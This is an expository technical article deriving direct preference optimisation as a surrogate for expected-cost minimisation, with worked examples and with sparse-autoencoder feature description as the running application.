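# Direct preference optimisation as a surrogate for minimising a cost function when correct outputs are unavailable

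## What is the problem when outputs can be scored but not written down?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training generative models, mostly language models, on pairs of outputs in which one is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to train on human preferences, but the method doesn't require a human judge, because any rule that gives outputs a numerical score can order a pair. DPO is therefore an option for tasks where the designer can measure the quality of an output but has no correct output to show the model. The goal in such a task is a low average cost over the model's own outputs. DPO instead minimises a surrogate loss, which is easier to lower and stands in for that average cost. Whether this substitution is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to minimise the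 average cost directly.

One example is describing what goes on inside a language model. The model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands, and researchers call each direction a feature. Many features respond to something a person could name, but the autoencoder's training doesn't name them, so someone has to infer their meanings afterwards. *SAGE* (2025) presents a system for doing this automatically, and gives the example of an autoencoder with 16,000 features, which needs 16,000 descriptions.

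Nobody knows the ideal description of a given feature. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as a feature for "stop" is too broad, while "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. Testing a proposed description is much easier than finding the right one. Researchers can have a language model write a text that fits the description, run the text through the model under study, and measure how strongly the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described the feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to that description, about an HTML button, produced an activation of 0. A rival description named the Dart programming language and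 its core library, and the text written from it produced an activation of 135.54. The second description is plainly better, but there is no reference answer to show whether it is the best one.

The catalogue's labels are sometimes treated as correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls them "gold" and trains models to write similar ones. It also scores descriptions by having a simulator model predict from each one where the feature will respond, then measuring the correlation between predicted and true activations. The best trained model scored 45.6 out of 100 and the gold labels 43.3. The gap is small, but if the gold labels were ideal descriptions, a model trained to imitate them could not have scored higher. Earlier labels were worse. When OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* scored machine-written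 descriptions of single neurons, the vast majority did poorly.

### The expected cost

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by drawing one token at random from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

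$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The logarithm of this product, the log-probability, is a sum over tokens and is easier to work with. The generator is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs; reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy. A cost function $C(x, y)$ assigns a number to a finished output, with lower being better, and its negative is a reward. In the example, $x$ is the feature, $y$ is the description, and $C$ could be the activation with its sign reversed. A ground-truth output is a known correct output for an input. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage of training.

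The aim is to choose $\theta$ so as to minimise the expected cost, the average cost of what the generator itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[C(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, C(x, y)$$

The parameters affect the probability of each description but not its cost, so training can only move probability from high-cost descriptions to low-cost ones.

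If a ground-truth output $y^*$ were available, one could train the model directly by raising $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, whose gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) standard software computes exactly. Without $y^*$, there are three separate obstacles, which are easy to confuse.

The sum over $y$ has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different descriptions of twenty tokens. The average cost of a few hundred sampled outputs is a fair estimate of the value of $J$, but training requires the gradient of $J$.

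That gradient cannot be computed by differentiating through a sampled text. When outputs are continuous, one can write the output as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise, then differentiate the cost through that function. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) call this the pathwise estimator in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*. With text, if the random draws are held fixed and one parameter changes slightly, the same tokens almost always come out and the cost stays the same, but occasionally a token changes and the cost jumps. The derivative along this path is therefore zero almost everywhere and carries no information. Rafailov and colleagues call the objective itself non-differentiable, but strictly, $J$ is smooth in $\theta$ because the probabilities are. Only differentiation through a sampled output fails, so the gradient may still be obtainable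 another way.

The cost may also be a black box. In the score that He and colleagues use, a separate language model writes several texts, the target model runs on each, and only the maximum of the resulting activations is returned. This difficulty is independent of the previous one, as a recent system from Anthropic shows. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the words. The cost is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. Their scorer is a neural network that they can differentiate from end to end, but the describing model's parameters affect the cost only through which description it samples, so they still had to train it by reinforcement learning.

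### A gradient from samples

The way round the second and third obstacles is a short piece of algebra. For a single input, with the gradient taken over $\theta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla J &= \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, C(x,y) \\
&= \sum_y C(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, C(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]
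\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The third multiplies and divides by the same probability, and the fourth uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument. The result is an average over the generator's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling outputs, scoring each, multiplying each cost by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and taking the mean. We only need the value of the cost for each output, so the cost function can be any black box.

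Statisticians call this the score-function gradient. In machine learning it is often called REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it in 1992. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when one of its several discoverers was working on nuclear reactor design. The samples have to be on-policy, meaning they come from the current generator. Off-policy data come from an earlier version or from elsewhere. Because each update changes the generator, new outputs have to be sampled and scored every time.

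The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the generator can produce only two outputs, A at cost 10 and B at cost 11, and has one parameter $\theta$, with A's probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. At $p = 0.5$ the true gradient is $-0.25$, so a step downhill raises $\theta$ and makes A more likely. A single sample gives an estimate of $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ if it is A and $11 \times (-0.5) = -5.5$ if it is B. These average to $-0.25$, but each is at least twenty times the size of the true gradient. Half the time the sign is also wrong, because drawing A, the better output, pushes A's probability down. The mean of 16 samples still has a standard error of about 1.3, five times the size of the true gradient.

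The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, the baseline, from every cost. The average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities sum to one and so the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples in the example give exactly $-0.25$ and the noise disappears, but only because the two outputs are equally likely. Good outputs are rare at the start of training, so a probability of 0.01 for A is closer to the situation there. At that probability, about 85% of batches of 16 samples contain no A, and no baseline can make up for the missing output.

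Sixteen is a realistic number of outputs per prompt. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note that even industrial training of language models often uses 16 or fewer, because generating them takes a lot of compute. Their own experiments on mathematics used four. With so few outputs, the baseline is itself a noisy estimate, so they reduce the noise by moving each prompt's average towards the average of the whole batch. Longer outputs probably make the problem worse, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, and one cost for the whole text multiplies every term, including those for tokens that didn't affect the result.

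The noise may also grow relative to the true gradient as training succeeds. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, define the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. They compute it exactly for linear and polynomial control systems and find that it typically rises as the policy nears the optimum, in some cases without bound. Language models differ greatly from control systems with continuous actions, so this result is at most suggestive. But the ratio also rises in the two-output example with the expected cost as baseline, from 0 at $p = 0.5$ to about 97 at $p = 0.99$.

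### An early case

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set up the problem in this form well before current language models. They wanted a network that predicts a beer's ratings from the text of a review and picks out the words that justify the prediction, its rationale. The training set contained reviews and ratings, but nobody had written rationales for it, so they were "never given during training".

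Their generator takes a review $x$ and gives a distribution over selections $z$, where $z_t$ is 1 if the rationale includes word $t$ and 0 if it does not. A second network, the encoder, predicts the ratings $y$ from the selected words alone (here $y$ is the known rating and $z$ the output). The cost of a selection has two parts:

$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \|\text{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

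The first part is the prediction error, which is large when the chosen words are not enough to recover the rating. The second penalises the number of words chosen and every switch between selecting and skipping, so it favours short, continuous phrases over scattered words. An average review in their data has about 145 words, which gives about $4 \times 10^{43}$ possible selections. Lei and colleagues therefore minimised the expected cost by sampling a few selections and applying the score-function gradient, derived as above. They trained the encoder at the same time with ordinary gradients, so their cost function changed during training, a complication that a fixed cost function avoids.

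The test set was about a thousand reviews in which annotators had marked which sentences concerned which aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the best generator selected were in the right sentences, against 80.6% for an attention model, which selects words by the weight the network places on them. The lead was narrower for smell (95.1% against 88.4%) and about as wide for palate (80.2% against 65.3%). The measure is lenient, since any word in the right sentence counts, and the recurrent networks are now outdated. But the results still show that a generator can learn to produce outputs it was never shown, given only a way to score its attempts. Precision was low in the early passes through the data and rose only after a period of exploration, as one would expect when the gradient depends on finding good selections by chance.

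### Staying close to the reference model

Left to itself, the expected cost has a crude minimum: put all probability on the cheapest output for each input, whatever that output looks like. Common practice is to add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(x, y)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

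The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the generator's outputs, and beta ($\beta$) is the weight on staying close to the reference model. The penalty can be read as an amount added to each output's cost. If the generator makes an output ten times as probable as the reference model does, the amount added is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

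Rafailov and colleagues, who write the same objective with a reward in place of a cost, give two reasons for the term. It keeps the generator in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the generator from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The first reason is somewhat weaker when the cost is a direct measurement, such as an activation, but still applies fully when a simulator or another language model does part of the scoring.

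Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work gives a further reason to use a KL penalty. Their cost function doesn't require descriptions to be readable, only that the second model can rebuild the activation from them. In early runs without initial supervised training on summaries, some of the describing models drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Starting from a model that already wrote sensible summaries and adding a KL penalty was enough to keep the text legible. The penalty thus helps preserve qualities that the reference model has and the cost function does not measure. However, the generator that minimises the penalised objective generally does not have the lowest expected cost, because it keeps some probability on higher-cost outputs, and more of it as $\beta$ grows.

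### Four ways to respond

Supervised fine-tuning raises the generator's log-probability of given target outputs. When no ground-truth output exists, the target has to be a substitute. Li and colleagues, for instance, use the description with the highest simulator score.

Logit matching trains the generator to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for each next token (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes those probabilities). It needs a teacher that already does the task well, and it doesn't use the cost function.

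Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the current generator, scores them, and follows the score-function gradient or one of its refinements. It minimises the expected cost directly, but it has the noise described above and needs new samples at every step.

Training on preference pairs takes two outputs for the same input, labels the one with the lower cost as chosen and the other as rejected, and discards the cost values. DPO then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It needs no sampling during this training.

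## How does DPO turn an expected cost into a loss on pairs?

The expected cost with a KL penalty has a closed-form minimiser, but it can't be computed for a language model because the formula contains a sum over every possible output. This sum cancels when two outputs for the same input are compared, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this cancellation. The derivation below follows theirs, with the reward set to minus the cost.

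In an example small enough to check by hand, the generator can produce only three outputs for one input: A, B and C, with costs 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the worst output is the most likely, and the expected cost is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.3$. Beta is 1.

### The best generator under the penalty

For a single input, the quantity to minimise over all distributions $\pi$ is the expected cost plus beta times the KL divergence. Both are averages over the generator's outputs, so they fit under one sum:

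$$\begin{aligned}
F(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, C(x,y) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \\
&= \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

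$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition the objective becomes

$$F(\pi) = \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser. It is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the cost rises, and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one.

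| Output | Reference probability | Cost | $e^{-\text{cost}}$ | Product | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The products add up to $Z = 0.378$. The optimum halves the expected cost, from 1.3 to 0.65, and its cost and KL penalty total 0.97. Always producing C would bring the cost to zero, but the KL penalty would be $\ln 5$, about 1.61, which is worse than the reference model's total of 1.3.

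*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The smaller beta is, the more the evidence counts. Output C would get a probability of only 0.27 at a beta of 4 but 0.80 at a beta of 0.5, and its probability approaches 1 as beta goes to zero.

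### The sum that nobody can compute

$Z(x)$ is quick to compute for three outputs, but for a description of twenty tokens it has $10^{100}$ terms, and each term needs a call to the cost function. In principle, we can estimate $Z(x)$ by sampling, because it is the average of $e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's outputs. But if $\beta$ is small compared with the differences in cost, nearly all of that average comes from rare, low-cost outputs. An output whose cost is $10\beta$ lower than a typical one's counts about 22,000 times as much, and a sample that misses it gives a badly wrong estimate.

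*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) is an exception. It replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference model's outputs. Apart from ties, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the task, so the normaliser is known and is the same for every input, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. This changes the objective, because a quantile depends only on how many outputs are worse, not on how much worse they are.

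Knowing $Z(x)$ would not be enough to generate text from $\pi^*$. A language model generates one token at a time, and computing the probability of the next token under $\pi^*$ requires a sum over all the ways of finishing the text. One could instead draw outputs from the reference model and keep each with a probability that falls as its cost rises. In the example, keeping C always, B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time gives exactly the optimal distribution and keeps 38% of the draws. With long outputs and a small beta, this method would reject almost every draw.

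### Solving for the cost

The formula for $\pi^*$ turns a cost into a probability, and it also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the cost in terms of the optimal generator's implicit reward $\hat r^*(x,y)$, which is beta times the log of the ratio between that generator's and the reference model's probability for the output:

$$C(x,y) = -\hat r^*(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

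This still contains $Z(x)$. But $Z(x)$ depends on the input alone, so it is the same number for every output. For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, subtracting one cost from the other removes it:

$$C(x,y_2) - C(x,y_1) = \hat r^*(x,y_1) - \hat r^*(x,y_2)$$

In the example, the implicit rewards are the log-ratios in the last column of the table. C's reward exceeds B's by 1, B's exceeds A's by 1, and C's exceeds A's by 2, which equal the differences in cost.

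The cost differences are also enough to recover the optimum without using $Z$. B's cost is 1 lower than A's, so its odds against A must be $e$ times the reference odds of 0.3 to 0.5, or 1.63. Likewise, the odds of C against B must be 1.81. The only probabilities for A, B and C that have these odds and add up to one are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

### From a difference to a loss

Someone who has the cost function could stop here and train the generator so that its implicit rewards differ by the measured amount, with a squared error as the loss. Rafailov and colleagues had human judgments in mind, and a person who prefers one summary to another does not supply a number. They therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ a logistic function of the difference in rewards, or here in costs:

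$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_2) - C(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal costs give a probability of 0.5. In the example, the costs of A and B differ by 1, as do those of B and C, so the soft label is 0.73 for B over A and for C over B. The gap between A and C is 2, which gives a soft label of 0.88 for C over A.

The cost difference inside the logistic function equals a difference in the optimal generator's implicit rewards. DPO puts the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and asks which parameters make the observed labels most probable. The implicit reward of the generator in training, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Write $y^+$ for the chosen output and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The loss is then

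$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier whose answer depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, two from the generator and two from the frozen reference model, and the reference model's two need computing only once. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for full rankings of several outputs, in which $Z(x)$ cancels in the same way. The derivation is not specific to text, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) goes through the same steps for diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

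For a pair with soft label $p$ and margin $m$, the average loss is $-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. The derivative is zero only when $\sigma(m) = p$, which under the Bradley-Terry model happens only when the margin equals the cost difference. Minimising the loss on all three pairs therefore determines all the odds, and so the whole distribution. The loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for every pair, because the generator starts as a copy of the reference model and all its implicit rewards are zero. At the optimum it is still 0.58 for the pairs with a cost difference of 1 and 0.37 for the pair with a cost difference of 2, because no generator can remove the uncertainty in the labels.

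### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket gives the direction, so a step downhill raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. Both texts already exist, so this requires only ordinary differentiation. The logistic factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the generator's implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong order. It starts at one half for every pair, rises towards 1 for pairs the generator ranks wrongly, and falls towards 0 for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the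 language model to degenerate.

The weight also explains why training stops at the optimum, where the implicit rewards give C a probability of 0.88 of being preferred to A. Of the labels for this pair, 88% prefer C, and each raises C's implicit reward relative to A's with a weight of 0.12. The other 12% prefer A, and each lowers it with a weight of 0.88, so the two effects cancel. Hard labels for this pair all prefer C, so nothing offsets the increase.

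A smaller beta moves the optimum further from the reference model, but it also slows training because beta multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several values of beta, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. At the smallest beta, 0.0005, the model hardly left the reference. Divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002, and fell to 0.54 with beta at 0.01. In theory, divergence at the optimum falls steadily as beta grows, but these runs did not reach the optimum. Anyone who lowers beta to let the generator move further may therefore also have to raise the learning rate. Optimisers that adapt their step size hide part of the effect,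 though Kruzhilov still saw it with one of them at very small values of beta.

Suppose that both outputs of every pair come from the generator itself and that the labels are soft. The initial weight on a pair is then $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 0.5$, which is about a quarter of the gap when the gap is small. Averaging over pairs gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2} \nabla J$, where $\nabla J$ is the score-function gradient of the expected cost, so DPO's first step is in the direction that reinforcement learning would take. However, DPO gives large gaps less weight than the expected cost does. A gap of 1 gets a weight of 0.23 rather than the proportional 0.25, and a gap of 2 gets 0.38 rather than 0.5.

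### Costs that differ only by a constant

The labels on pairs don't depend on the level of the costs. If A, B and C cost 7, 6 and 5, every label stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues use two lemmas and a theorem to answer the concerns that DPO therefore learns the wrong cost function and that writing a reward as a log-ratio of probabilities rules some rewards out.

They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the input, $f(x)$. The first lemma is that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities, since $f(x)$ cancels in the difference, so the labels cannot determine $f(x)$. The second is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal generator, so finding it does not require knowing $f(x)$. For example, adding 5 to every cost multiplies both $Z$ and each product in the table by $e^{-5}$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

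By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for some distribution $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every output some probability. To prove this, subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$. The result is in the same class as $r$, because the subtracted term depends only on the input, and by the rearranged formula for $\pi^*$ it is the implicit reward of the optimal generator. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward, the one whose normaliser equals 1. In the example, its values are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which correspond to costs of 1.03, 0.03 and −0.97. Using the log-ratio form therefore loses no generality, because it only selects one reward from each class.

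DPO needs no baseline, because the level of the costs cancels within each pair, but implicit rewards are not comparable across inputs. If one feature has an excellent description and another has only mediocre ones, the best description of each may still get the same implicit reward. A researcher therefore cannot use implicit rewards to tell which features the generator describes well.

### When the replacement is exact

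Minimising the DPO loss gives the same generator as minimising the penalised expected cost if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs cover the possible outputs, there are enough pairs, and the model is flexible enough to represent the optimum. In practice none of these conditions holds completely.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for the first condition. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when their log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, sum to zero around every triangle of three outputs. In the example, the sum for C over B, B over A and A over C is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Soft labels computed from costs always pass, because each output has one number and the log-odds are differences between those numbers. A consistent ranking is not sufficient. If a judge preferred the better output 90%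 of the time whatever the gap, each log-odds would be 2.2 in size and the triangle would sum to $2.2 + 2.2 - 2.2 = 2.2$. No set of implicit rewards can match such labels, so a larger model would not help. The obvious way to use a cost function, always marking the lower-cost output as chosen, fails more severely because a preference with probability 1 has infinite log-odds. Rafailov and colleagues labelled their pairs this way in their one experiment with a known reward.

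The labels also need the right scale. Kruzhilov notes that the beta in the DPO loss is the weight on the KL penalty divided by the noise scale of the labels. A designer can't choose how noisy human annotators are, but does choose the noise scale when computing soft labels from costs, perhaps without noticing. If the labels in the example used half of each cost gap, they would be 0.62 and 0.73. With beta still at 1, DPO would then find the optimum for a KL weight of 2, where the expected cost is 0.97 instead of 0.65.

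Coverage matters because a pair constrains only the outputs in it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this precise in a lemma. Not every pair has to appear. In the example, B against A and C against B are enough, because they determine the gap between A and C. But if C never appears, the loss fixes the odds of B against A at 1.63 and doesn't constrain C's probability. A generator with those odds that gives C no probability minimises the loss, yet its expected cost is 1.38, higher than the reference model's 1.3.

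Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a bound for pairs sampled from the reference model. The shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $K\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward over the reference model's outputs, and $K$ is the largest factor by which a generator's probability for any output can exceed the reference model's. If the reference model gives some output zero probability, $K$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Language models give every text some probability, so $K$ is finite, but it may be so large that the bound is useless. Song and colleagues add that the usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every output, which they consider unrealistic. With $10^{100}$ possible descriptions, the pairs can include only a tiny fraction, and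 the implicit reward for the rest depends on how the network generalises.

The amount of data needed depends on the labels. If each comparison gives a single verdict, estimating a probability takes many verdicts. For example, an estimate of 0.73 from 100 verdicts on the same pair has a standard error of about 0.04. Soft labels computed from an exact cost do not have this noise, so the data only needs to include enough different inputs and outputs.

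The derivation relies on the last condition in its first step, which minimises over all distributions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the model is more limited, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the implicit rewards the model can express, and that "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In their example, restated in costs, three equally likely outputs P, Q and R cost 1, 0 and 2. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise P only by lowering Q. Nearly all the pairs compare P with R. P is the better of the two, so DPO raises it, and Q, the best output, loses probability. With beta at 1 and the other pairs negligible, Q falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and the expected cost rises from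 1 to about 1.15. Reinforcement learning on the true cost would lower $\theta$ instead. DPO fails here even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the data are unlimited and the minimisation is exact, so clean labels and unlimited data are not sufficient. However, one parameter and such lopsided data make this an extreme case, and it is little evidence of how often large networks behave like this.

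Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for another condition, that the optimal generator must give the preferred output of each pair the higher probability. The optimum can violate this condition. If beta in the example exceeds about 1.96, A remains more probable than B at the optimum despite costing more, and at a beta of 3 the probabilities are 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, with the costlier outputs more probable. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then optimises something other than the penalised objective. That seems mistaken, because the cancellation of $Z(x)$ and the Bradley-Terry step hold whichever output is more probable, and with the soft labels above DPO arrives at the same three probabilities. They acknowledge in their appendix that reinforcement learning under the same penalty also ends up favouring the worse output. Both methods do so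 because beta is too large for a reference model that starts out giving the wrong outputs higher probability.

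## How are the pairs made from a cost function?

DPO trains on pairs, but a cost function scores one output at a time. Anyone who combines them has to decide which outputs to sample, which to compare and which to leave out. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Warm up the generator by supervised fine-tuning on whatever example outputs exist, even poor ones, so that it sometimes produces a good output.
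2. Sample several outputs from it for each input.
3. Compute the cost of each output.
4. Discard the inputs whose outputs all cost nearly the same.
5. For each remaining input, pick two outputs and label the cheaper one chosen and the dearer one rejected.
6. Train the generator on these pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy of the warmed-up generator as the reference model.
7. Sample new outputs from the trained generator and repeat steps 3 to 6.

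He and colleagues went through all seven to train SAEExplainer, the system that produced the description of the Dart feature.

### SAEExplainer, step by step

SAEExplainer describes a sparse autoencoder feature using the feature's direction in the target model's activations, whereas many systems show a language model the texts that activate the feature most. The explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the target model, so its internal vectors have the same number of dimensions as the feature's direction. Its prompt contains a placeholder. After the second layer, the software rescales the feature's direction to match the size of the activation at the placeholder and adds it to that activation. The explainer then generates a description as usual.

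For the warm-up on Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues trained the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's default descriptions of 10,000 features, which GPT-4o-mini had written. They then sampled six descriptions for each of 5,000 other features. A separate language model writes four short texts from each description, and the description's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of them. One round needs 120,000 texts. Building the pairs took three to four hours per round on a single GPU, while the DPO training took about one hour.

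A feature has to pass two thresholds. Its best description must reach a minimum activation, which was 10 for layer 20, the first layer tested. The gap between its best and worst descriptions must also be at least 10% of the best score. The first threshold removes features that none of the six descriptions fits, and the second removes features whose descriptions are about equally good.

The chosen description is the one with the highest score. The rejected one is usually the best of those that score at least 15% below the chosen one. If the six scores are 40, 36, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the limit is 34 and the rejected description is the one that scored 33. Such an example is called a hard negative, because it is difficult to tell from a good one. He and colleagues describe their hard negatives as plausible descriptions that fail to activate the feature, but under this rule a rejected description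 may activate it quite strongly. The label is also hard, meaning that it records only which description scored higher, so a gap of 7 counts as much as a gap of 40.

In the second round, the model from the first round writes new descriptions, mostly for the same 5,000 features, and also becomes the new reference model. This weakens the tie to the original model. If the labels were soft and each round reached its optimum, the two rounds would combine as

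$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)}$$

He and colleagues set beta to 0.1 and then 0.15, which would be equivalent to a single round with a beta of 0.06. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, two rounds at a beta of 1 would raise C's probability to 0.80, compared with 0.53 after one round. Hard labels don't have this simple optimum, but with them too, each change of reference model lets the generator move further from where it started.

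### How well it worked

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 unseen features per layer. For generative accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences from a description, and the measure is the share that reach half of the feature's highest recorded activation. The input score is the share of features for which sentences written to fit the description activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do. For the output score, the experimenters amplify the feature while the target model writes, and a judge model has to pick the resulting text out of three sets using the description. These are the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B:

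| Source of the descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

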